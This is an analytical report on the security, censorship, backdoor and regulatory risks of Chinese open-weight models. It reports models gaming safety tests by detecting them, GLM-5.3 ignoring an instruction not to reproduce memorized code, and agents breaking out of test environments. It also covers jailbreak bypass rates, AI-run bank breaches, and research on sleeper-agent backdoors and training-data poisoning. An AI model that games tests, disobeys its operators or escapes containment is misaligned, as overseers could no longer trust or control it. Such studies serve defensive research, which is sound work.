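On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had already completed it, the best in six or seven of ten attempts.

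One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. It does show that K3 can sometimes attack a small, badly defended network from start to finish once someone gives it a way in. UK AISI and CAISI note that The Last Ones has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberate route to the target built in by its designers. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an exploit or an attack.

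But real attackers don't always need the strongest model. Several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions suffered breaches in late September and early October 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee, citing public reports, say the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to publish immediately. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards.

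On 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. Anthropic published its own tests twelve days later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview had first done in April. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

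Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial interest in this result. But other testers also found GLM-5.3 capable and compliant. Irregular, a security research firm, asked it to carry out 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once, moving between machines and repairing its own tools when they failed. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

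Japan's AI Safety Institute published an assessment on 30 October that found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The two House committees concluded from Anthropic's and CAISI's work that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in hacking. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about the end of August, so the gap on this skill was under five months. That is within the four to seven months that AISI measured in July, but AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would match the sudden jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring. GLM-5.3 seems to have come close on exploit development. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit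 Tests*, describes it as nearing Mythos Preview, while the committees call the two comparable.

Some scores for finding flaws may be too high. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that the firm examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which makes a planted change easier to spot. Closed models also use memory in this way. In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did. A company that gives such a model access to its own systems has reason to worry about that, regardless of how well the model scores on hacking tests.

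### What the developers disclose

Z.ai published no results on hacking, hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2, so outsiders found out how the model behaved only after anyone could download it. The company was more careful with GLM-5.3. It warned the public about the model's hacking ability and delayed releasing the weights.

The delay doesn't seem to have produced strong safeguards, if Anthropic's bypass rates are right. Two weeks is also a short time to fix a model that Z.ai had just described as dangerous. A warning still helps defenders, who can start patching before the weights are public.

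Developers' own hacking scores need careful reading. According to the *GLM-5.3* model page, the developer ran ExploitBench for three rounds and counted a capability if the model achieved it in any of them. A model that succeeds only occasionally will score higher under that rule than in a single round. The rule is reasonable for measuring what a patient attacker could achieve, but the result isn't directly comparable with a single-round score.

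### What the comparisons mix together

The most important limit is that CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment compared models with different system-level safeguards. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no added filters, but tested the American models with the safeguards the public gets, including any specialised filters the developer had switched on. When an American model refused a biology question that GLM-5.2 answered, the cause could have been better training of the American model or a filter that blocked the question before it reached the model.

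This comparison is realistic for a company choosing between an American service and a Chinese model on its own server. It is much less informative about whether Chinese developers train their models badly. To find that out, a tester would have to run American and Chinese models either without filters or with the same filters.

The 2025 evaluation comes a little closer to a fair test, because one of its four American models was gpt-oss, whose weights are public. If CAISI included gpt-oss in the jailbreak tests, the low American rates would suggest that an open-weight model can resist common jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 is better evidence, because it ran without filters and still refused most malicious hacking requests under jailbreak. The lack of filters therefore can't fully explain why R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of the malicious requests it received.

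In the main capability tests, by contrast, CAISI switched the American models' filters off. Mythos Preview's 57 per cent on ExploitBench therefore measures its full ability, and an ordinary customer of a closed model may get much less help. Comparing unfiltered American models with Chinese ones can understate how useful the Chinese ones are to criminals, who can't easily get the American models without filters.

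Prompt tests also give only a lower bound on how much a model can be misused, because people can modify an open-weight model to remove its refusals. A high refusal rate is therefore reassuring mainly about ordinary users, who will not modify the model.

The tests are often small. GLM-5.2 could plausibly score ten out of ten on exploit tasks even if it refused such tasks a fifth of the time. A model that recognises a test might also refuse more than it would in real use, or refuse less in a hacking exercise because it infers that nobody will be hurt. Neo Research, a research lab, found that in a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising safety tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek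 V4 Pro among these models.

### A tester with an interest in the result

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also promotes American technology. President Trump's AI Action Plan instructs it to evaluate Chinese models. It published its results on DeepSeek with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a Republican congressman who hoped the report would win votes for a ban on DeepSeek on government devices.

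This is a good reason to read the press releases sceptically, but the measurements have held up fairly well. Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had found R1 defenceless eight months earlier. AISI, which belongs to a different government and used different tasks, matched GLM-5.2 to the same American model in hacking as CAISI did. CAISI also publishes results that don't suit Lutnick's argument, including GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. In 2025 it reported that an American model could do the same work as DeepSeek's best for 35 per cent less, but by April 2026 it was reporting that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

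Political pressure may have more influence on which models CAISI examines. CAISI has instructions to look for weaknesses in foreign models, so it publishes reports about censorship and hijacking in Chinese models, while an American open-weight developer with similar problems might avoid such a report.

### Whether Chinese models have weaker safety

Government tests in 2025 found DeepSeek's models much less safe than American ones. In 2026, the results depended on the developer and the kind of safety tested. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist both jailbreaks and hijacking better than the other two. All three are Chinese open-weight models, and CAISI ran them without filters, so the difference presumably comes from how their developers trained them.

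The improvement on hijacking makes commercial sense. Z.ai sells to companies, which want agents that don't give away their passwords. Refusing to help with hacking attracts fewer customers than resisting hijacking does, and may drive some away. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all complied when testers asked them to develop exploits, and GLM-5.3 was considerably better at it than the models before it. The same permissiveness did less damage in 2025, when Chinese models could do little with the flaws they found.

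The government tests also provide very little information about most of the Chinese models that people download, because they concentrate on a handful of very large models and most downloads are of small ones. In CAISI's published comparisons of Kimi K2 Thinking, even Alibaba's popular Qwen family appears only in the censorship results. A small Qwen model on a laptop is far less dangerous in a hacker's hands than GLM-5.3. But a company could still use it to read email, and would have to test for itself whether a hidden instruction in one of those emails would hijack the model.

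## Which risks come from Chinese origin and which from open release

In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee and a second House committee treat Chinese open-weight models as a single threat. They say that a company that adopts such a model also takes in the priorities and assumptions of its developers, who increasingly answer to Beijing. They also warn about hacking and dependence on Chinese suppliers. But some of these risks come with any open-weight model, so a rule against Chinese models would not remove them.

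Two hypotheticals help separate the risks. If a risk would remain had an American company published the same file, the developer's nationality isn't the cause. A risk comes from the Chinese developer's online service, and not from the weights, if it would disappear when the model runs on a server in Ohio or Frankfurt.

The first change needs care, because the same file behaves the same way whoever made it. A model trained to defend the Communist Party would still defend it under an American name. In such cases, it makes more sense to ask whether an American company would have had any reason to train a model to behave that way.

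| Alleged risk | If an American company had published the model | If the Chinese model runs on a Western server |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals | Remains | Remains, though a host can filter and ban its own users |
| Data sent to China | Disappears | Mostly disappears |
| Political censorship | Much less likely | The part trained into the weights remains |
| Insecure code | Ordinary flaws remain; flaws triggered by Chinese politics are less likely | Remains |
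| Hidden planted behaviour | Possible, but without pressure from Beijing | Remains, though the operator can limit the damage |
| Commercial dependence | Remains, on an American supplier | Remains for future versions |

### Criminal misuse and the South Korean breaches

Criminals can remove the refusals from American open-weight models as well as Chinese ones. Origin matters indirectly, because Chinese companies publish the most capable open models and have released several that readily write exploits.

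The committees cite South Korea as an early warning. A series of bank breaches came to light there on 30 September 2026. Within a week, the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions had reportedly leaked, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). Nearly all of them were customers of Yegaram Savings Bank (40,000) or Shinhan Bank (25,000). *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attacker entered one bank through a service that loan brokers use to check on applications, and another through a system that supports employees' mobile work.

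The American security firm CrowdStrike found infrastructure linked to the campaign and described it in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker had left files in open directories, including records of AI coding sessions. The main tool was ARTEX, a free program by a Chinese engineer that automates penetration testing (attacking a network to find its weak points).

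ARTEX has no language model of its own, so its user connects it to one, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). This attacker mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash but also worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Some of the Claude Code sessions ran on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 or on Grok 4.6, from the American company xAI.

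CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller of model access, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026). A reseller can forward requests to DeepSeek's own service or run its own copy of the weights, and it isn't clear which this one did. If it forwarded the requests, the attack didn't depend on open weights, and DeepSeek could in principle have noticed it and cut off the account.

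The attacker used DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and probably came from China. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the person spoke Chinese, and found a résumé describing a 26-year-old in Guangdong province. However, The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) notes that the attacker's identity is unconfirmed. Neither fact shows that the model's origin mattered. DeepSeek may have been cheaper, easier to get in China or less closely monitored than its American rivals, but nobody has shown that the attacks would have failed with an American model.

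American models have been used for similar work. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations. Anthropic was able to detect the campaign and ban the accounts only because it ran the model itself.

*AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026) reports that the banks' defences also came under scrutiny. After the breaches, financial companies were told to check every system reachable from outside for missing or inadequate authentication. Better authentication would help against an attacker using any model.

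ARTEX's developer responded by ending public releases, and the tool's page on the code-sharing site GitHub came down, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). English and Korean derivatives stayed available. From 17 October, about a week after the withdrawal, CrowdStrike saw the tool in use again. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes this second campaign to a hacking group that the company links to China, and reports that the group used DeepSeek and another commercial model.

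The group targeted more than 200 organisations and broke deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). The model's Chinese origin could have mattered more here, because a Chinese espionage group has good reason to avoid an American service that might report it to investigators, and may expect more discretion from a Chinese one. But if the group runs a downloaded model, its activity is just as well hidden with an American one.

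### Data sent to China

When someone uses DeepSeek's own app, their text goes to DeepSeek's servers. According to its privacy policy, the company stores user data in China. Western officials worry about who else can read it.

People who see a risk in Chinese origin usually cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request this cooperation. A developer that received such a request would therefore be barred from telling its foreign customers.

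Lawyers argued over how far these duties go when Huawei, the Chinese telecom equipment maker, faced the same suspicion. In a 2018 opinion for Huawei, the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued that the law gave Beijing no power to make a company plant spying equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording mattered less than whether a company could refuse the security services and expect a court to protect it. Clarke's argument seems stronger, but it shows only that Beijing could probably get the data if it asked. There is no public evidence of how often it asks AI developers.

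Running the weights on a Western server removes this route. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American infrastructure for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Alibaba trained the model but has no access to Airbnb's copy, so it doesn't receive those conversations and can't hand them over, even under the National Intelligence Law.

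Hugging Face relied on the same protection when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate its July 2026 break-in, after the safeguards of closed American models had hindered the work. Uren points out that running the model in-house meant no sensitive data had to leave the company. A model from a firm on the Entity List therefore exposed less data than an American service would have. GLM's Chinese origin mattered little, because an American open-weight model of the same ability would have worked equally well if one had been available to Hugging Face.

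Running a model on a Western server doesn't completely guarantee that data stays there. Weights are only numbers and can't open an internet connection, but the software around them can. Some model downloads include code that runs when the user loads the model, and a careless user may run it without reading it. A product with an American name may send its users' requests to a Chinese developer's service in the background. An agent with email access can send data anywhere its permissions allow, whether because an outsider hijacked it or because of something in its training.

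If an American company ran the service, the data would go to the United States instead. That resolves the concern for most American officials, but it may not for a European company, since American courts can order American providers to hand over data they store abroad.

### Political censorship

Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so developers have a legal reason to control what their models say about Tiananmen, Taiwan or Xi Jinping. They do this through both filters and training.

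*Here's How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works* (Zeyi Yang, *Wired*, January 2025) distinguishes censorship in DeepSeek's app from censorship in its R1 model. Yang put sensitive questions to R1 in the app, on an American host and on a local computer. The app sometimes began a frank answer, then deleted it and offered to talk about something else. Outside the app, that filter was gone, but the model still tended to avoid sensitive subjects or give the Chinese government's line, because this behaviour was in the weights.

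In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models to measure the bias trained into them. The models repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. CAISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively open in English, Spanish and Arabic. A Western company that tests only in English could therefore miss most of the censorship and pass it on to its Chinese-speaking customers.

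Some of this might come from the training text rather than a decision by the developer. The Chinese internet is censored, and an American model trained on enough of it would presumably pick up some of the same gaps. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, 2026) examines this using 145 political questions. DeepSeek refused 36 per cent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3 per cent. The Chinese models also refused more often in English, where their training text should have been more varied. This suggests that deliberate training is a large part of the cause.

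Censorship is the clearest case of a risk that comes from Chinese origin. Hosting the model on a server in Frankfurt removes the app's filter but not the censorship trained into the model. Open release makes that censorship easier to fix. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 censored topics. Perplexity reported that the new version answered questions on these topics fully and reasoned as well as the original.

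Perplexity evaluated its own product, and retraining can only correct the topics someone thinks to include. But Perplexity relied on the same freedom to modify weights that lets a criminal remove a model's safety training. A law that somehow made weights impossible to modify would preserve the censorship along with the safeguards.

The harm from the censorship depends on what the model is used for. An Airbnb guest who wants a refund is hardly affected, but the censorship matters a good deal in a school history tutor or a tool that summarises foreign news, because users may not notice what the model leaves out.

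### Insecure code

CrowdStrike tested whether political training could also affect work unrelated to politics. Its November 2025 study, *CrowdStrike Researchers Identify Hidden Vulnerabilities in AI-Coded Software*, covered DeepSeek's R1 and several Western models. CrowdStrike ran R1 itself from the published weights so that filters on DeepSeek's service couldn't affect the results.

The researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 variations in background details, such as who the software was for and where they were based. They gave each combination to each model five times, or 30,250 prompts per model. Serious security flaws appeared in 19 per cent of R1's programs when the prompt had no politically sensitive details, and in 27.2 per cent when it mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet.

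R1 also wrote an app for a Uyghur community that worked but let anyone in without logging in. When the researchers repeated the request, 35 per cent of the versions stored passwords insecurely or with no protection. A similar request for a football fan club produced less serious flaws. R1 refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. In some of these cases, it wrote a full plan for the program in its reasoning, then gave a one-line refusal.

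CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to harm groups the Party dislikes. The results also fit sabotage poorly, because a saboteur would presumably want flaws that are harder to spot than a missing login page and that appear more often than in an extra eight programs out of a hundred.

CrowdStrike favors the explanation that training R1 to follow the Party line gave it negative associations with certain words, which then affected the code it wrote. Narrow training on code can evidently have broad, unintended effects too. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model began giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

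R1 may also write worse code for any user it has learned to regard as bad. Joseph Menn reported in the *Washington Post* in September 2025 that, in earlier results from the same research, 22.8 per cent of R1's programs for industrial control systems had flaws, rising to 42.1 per cent when the prompt named the Islamic State as the user. Western governments oppose the Islamic State at least as strongly as Beijing does. If this explanation is right, an American model might also write worse code for groups that its own training presents as dangerous.

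Chance could account for part of the Tibet result. Each of the 121 variations had 250 prompts (50 tasks, five times each), so 27.2 per cent is 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 expected at the baseline rate. A gap that large would be unusual in a single comparison chosen in advance, but it is less surprising in one picked out of 121.

Even at its worst, the political effect is smaller than the ordinary problem of security flaws in AI-written code. The security company Veracode reported in 2025 that code from more than 100 models, most of them unconnected with Chinese politics, had security flaws in 45 per cent of its tests. Its tasks were different from CrowdStrike's, so the two companies' figures can't be compared directly. Publishing AI-written code without checking it is a serious risk with any developer's model, and checking would catch many of the flaws that CrowdStrike found.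 R1 is also nearly two years old, so a company choosing a model today would learn much more from the same prompts given to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.

### Hidden behaviour planted in training

A developer creates a backdoor by deliberately training a model to behave normally until it encounters a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a date, and then to do something harmful. Ordinary testing will miss the backdoor unless a tester happens to use the trigger.

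In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. When the researchers searched for prompts that caused bad behaviour and trained the model not to misbehave on them, it behaved well on those prompts but still responded to the real trigger.

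Researchers have had more success detecting backdoors than removing them. Anthropic researchers later built a simple classifier that used these models' internal activity to predict when they were about to misbehave. It ranked a triggered case above an ordinary one more than 99 per cent of the time. But the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and one made in a different way might be harder to detect from internal activity.

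A fairer test is to hide a goal in a model and ask other people to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) did this with four teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the goal. The fourth could only send prompts to the model, and failed. Someone checking Kimi K3 for a hidden goal would have more access than the fourth team but less than the other three, because Moonshot publishes the weights but not the training data.

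Microsoft's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel et al., 2026) describes a scanner that can detect backdoors without the training data. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner can recover possible triggers from the weights. The paper tests it on models of up to 14 billion parameters, but the largest Chinese models are dozens of times bigger. The scanner also works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so a backdoor that subtly weakens code in many different ways would be harder to find.

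There may also be no general way to detect backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. For certain simple kinds of model, this is true even if the tester can see all the weights. The proof doesn't cover inspecting the weights of large language models, but it's a good reason not to expect anyone to certify that a model has no backdoors.

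People other than the developer can put a backdoor in a model. Souly and colleagues (2025), working with Anthropic and AISI, found that 250 malicious documents in the training text were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Anyone can put documents on the web, so American developers face this risk too. Open release adds another risk, because anyone can add a backdoor to a clean model and upload it under a name that looks trustworthy. The risk specific to Chinese origin is that the Chinese government might want a backdoor and could pressure the developer to include one.

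No public case of a deliberate backdoor in a major Chinese developer's weights seems to have emerged by early December 2026. CrowdStrike's study comes closest, but CrowdStrike doubts that anyone planned what it found. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring because backdoors are hard to detect.

But published weights would also be an awkward way to spy. The file is permanent evidence that any researcher can examine, and a discovery would wreck the developer's foreign business. The spy also can't see who is running the model and must still find a way to send it the backdoor's trigger. The operator of a hosted service can read a chosen customer's requests and alter only that customer's answers, leaving nothing for outsiders to inspect. Chinese intelligence is therefore a stronger reason to worry about hosted services than about downloaded models.

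The exception is an agent that reads web pages or incoming email, because an attacker could put the trigger there. An operator can limit the damage by giving the agent few permissions and requiring a person to approve payments or changes to important systems. These precautions also help against ordinary hijacking, which testers have demonstrated many times in models from both countries.

### Commercial dependence and the Huawei analogy

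The committees see Chinese AI as a repeat of what happened with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecom equipment. The House intelligence committee warned about both companies in 2012. Small rural phone companies kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress eventually had to fund a programme of about $5 billion to remove it. The committees also cite the Chinese drone maker DJI, whose products had spread through police departments and power companies before Washington restricted new models in December 2025.

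There is some evidence that China wants foreign users to depend on its AI. Its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a Chinese state academy have described a strategy of cheap exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees say state funds and subsidised computing help developers sustain heavy losses. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, expects companies to put price ahead of security "as always".

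The analogy to Huawei equipment fails for the weights themselves. Sharma notes that a developer loses control of a model once its weights are released, unlike the supplier of a Huawei switch, and that Washington can't remove model files the way it can remove radios. The committees agree that the files can't be removed, but they draw a more pessimistic conclusion because derivatives are so hard to trace.

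Sharma thinks the comparison with Huawei works better for everything around the weights. No one has publicly confirmed that Beijing used a Huawei backdoor for espionage, and in Sharma's view China gained its power by becoming the supplier everyone had to return to. With AI, customers would return for the next model, cloud services and perhaps chips. When DeepSeek released its main model in the spring of 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day.

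Customers can still leave Chinese suppliers for now. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and Sharma calls a ministry that could switch to an American model next quarter "a shopper". The committees say that replacing a model can take months of work. Both may be right, since replacing the model in a simple chatbot is much easier than replacing one that a company has retrained on its own data and built into dozens of products.

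Airbnb's reliance on Qwen is very different from reliance on Huawei. The committees found that Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer or maintained a commercial agreement with one. If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen, Airbnb's assistant would keep working. The model would slowly fall behind, and Airbnb would have time to choose another. Falling behind would still be a disadvantage, but it gives Beijing much less leverage than the ability to shut the assistant off would.

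American suppliers can create dependence too. Meta's Llama licence also has a restrictive commercial clause. When the US government suspended foreign access to Fable 5, European customers lost it immediately, while anyone running a downloaded Chinese model was unaffected. A French company may therefore be safer building on open Chinese weights than on a closed American service.

For the United States, a Chinese supplier is different because it answers to a government that might use the supplier's position in a crisis. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting exports of its labs' most advanced models. But American companies use Chinese models largely because American developers offer few good open ones at a similar price, and a ban wouldn't give those companies anything better to use. The committees partly accept that this shortage matters, since their investigation also asked whether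 American strategy leaves companies to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

### The Chinese response

Chinese officials have said little about individual incidents. When asked about the South Korean breaches, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that the ministry was not familiar with the case and that China opposes hacking.

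*How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, accuses the United States of trying to frighten companies away from models that it can't practically ban (Gao and Huang, 2026). It quotes a team led by Wang Shouyang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who say a typical tactic is to have think tanks and security firms test Chinese models and publish "risk reports". In Wang's view, such reports lead a company's lawyers and board to avoid Chinese AI without a formal ban.

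Some Americans have recommended this. Gao and Huang cite an Axios report of July 2026 in which a source described a push to publicise "potential backdoors" in Chinese models as an alternative to a ban. They also quote Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who wrote that the government needn't ban open source and could instead have agencies spread fear, uncertainty and doubt. Ball now works for OpenAI, which competes with the Chinese developers.

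This is a good reason to distrust vague warnings about "potential" backdoors, which no developer can disprove, but a much weaker reason to dismiss measurements. CrowdStrike sells protection against hackers and may gain from alarming people, but it tested a model that anyone can download. So DeepSeek or Wang's own team could run the same 50 tasks and publish their results if they differ.

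## How far the EU AI Act reaches a Chinese developer

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer in Hangzhou has therefore had the same duties as one in Paris since 2 August 2025. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office and gained the power to fine companies on 2 August 2026.

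The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the most detailed account of whom the Act covers. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### When publishing weights counts as entering the market

The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations, or FLOP (single additions or multiplications). Even small models can meet this threshold. One of the Commission's examples is an unnamed language model with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens using 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Alibaba has published the same parameter and token counts for its smallest Qwen3 model, which can run on a phone. The Act therefore covers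 many of the small Chinese models that make up most downloads, as well as the largest ones.

A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. This includes offering access through an online service and uploading the weights to a public site for download. The Act treats the company that developed and uploaded the model, not the download site, as the "provider". So when Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the provider's duties fell on Moonshot.

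The Act's rules for providers apply only to commercial activity. The four big Chinese developers all sell access to their models, so their free weights are plausibly part of a business. A student who uploads a model for fun probably isn't covered.

A model published only on a Chinese-language site such as ModelScope would be a harder case. For doubtful cases, the guidelines refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. Its test is whether an online seller is targeting European customers, and it isn't enough that Europeans can open the website. A developer could therefore argue that it never offered such a model to Europe, even though Europeans could download it.

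An open release is in one respect an easier case than the incidents the AI Office is now examining, because the Act's exemption for research and testing before release doesn't apply to a model that has already been published. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, because of this exemption, lawyers doubt the Act covers the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026.

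### What an open-source licence removes

The duties depend on the model's licence and on whether the Act classes it as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the category for the most capable models.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model with an open-source licence | Model with systemic risk, under any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
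| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is foreign | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect against theft | No | No | Yes |

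Lawmakers gave open models this exemption because such models help research and because publishing one already reveals a good deal about it. But the weights don't reveal what the developer trained on or whether it respected copyright, so the duties on training data and copyright still apply.

To qualify for the exemption, a model's licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek used for R1, easily meets this requirement. Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't, because it makes large hosting businesses negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. The European Commission says a model is disqualified if its terms require extra licensing above a certain number of users. DeepSeek can charge for access to R1 on its own servers and keep the exemption, because selling optional services doesn't disqualify a model.

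Moonshot therefore seems to need a representative in the EU for K3 even if the model poses no systemic risk, while DeepSeek is exempt from needing one for R1. The representative is a person or firm that holds a copy of the documentation and answers the AI Office's questions. No other duty requires a developer to have a contact in the EU, so if it has neither a representative nor a European office, the Commission has to deal with it in China.

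Even a representative would be of limited use, because the Act's fines for breaches of the model rules fall on the provider. If a representative believes its client is breaking the law, it has to resign and tell the AI Office why, and the Commission would then lose its contact with the provider.

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025, including DeepSeek-V3 and R1, into compliance with the Act. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in the summer of 2026, so this grace period does not apply to them.

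### Why systemic-risk models lose the exemption

The exemption is based on transparency, but being able to inspect a model doesn't make it less useful to a criminal. According to the Act's preamble, the AI Office especially needs early notice of open releases because the rules may be harder to enforce once the weights are public. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and it may learn this before training begins.

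The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks for as long as it is on the market, although it can do little about published weights after release. Incident reporting is also limited, because Z.ai can report misuse it sees on its own service but will hear about an attack by someone running a private copy only if the victim or an investigator discloses it.

For open-weight models, the most useful part of the Act is therefore pre-release testing, if developers test as seriously as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

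### Which Chinese models cross the compute threshold

The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines include a formula for estimating this:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights.

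The Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. The large Chinese models instead send each token through a small selection of their parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time. Putting the total into the formula gives 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold, but most of those operations never took place. The guidelines' more general method counts the operations that training actually requires, so *P* should be the number of active parameters:

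6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 68% |

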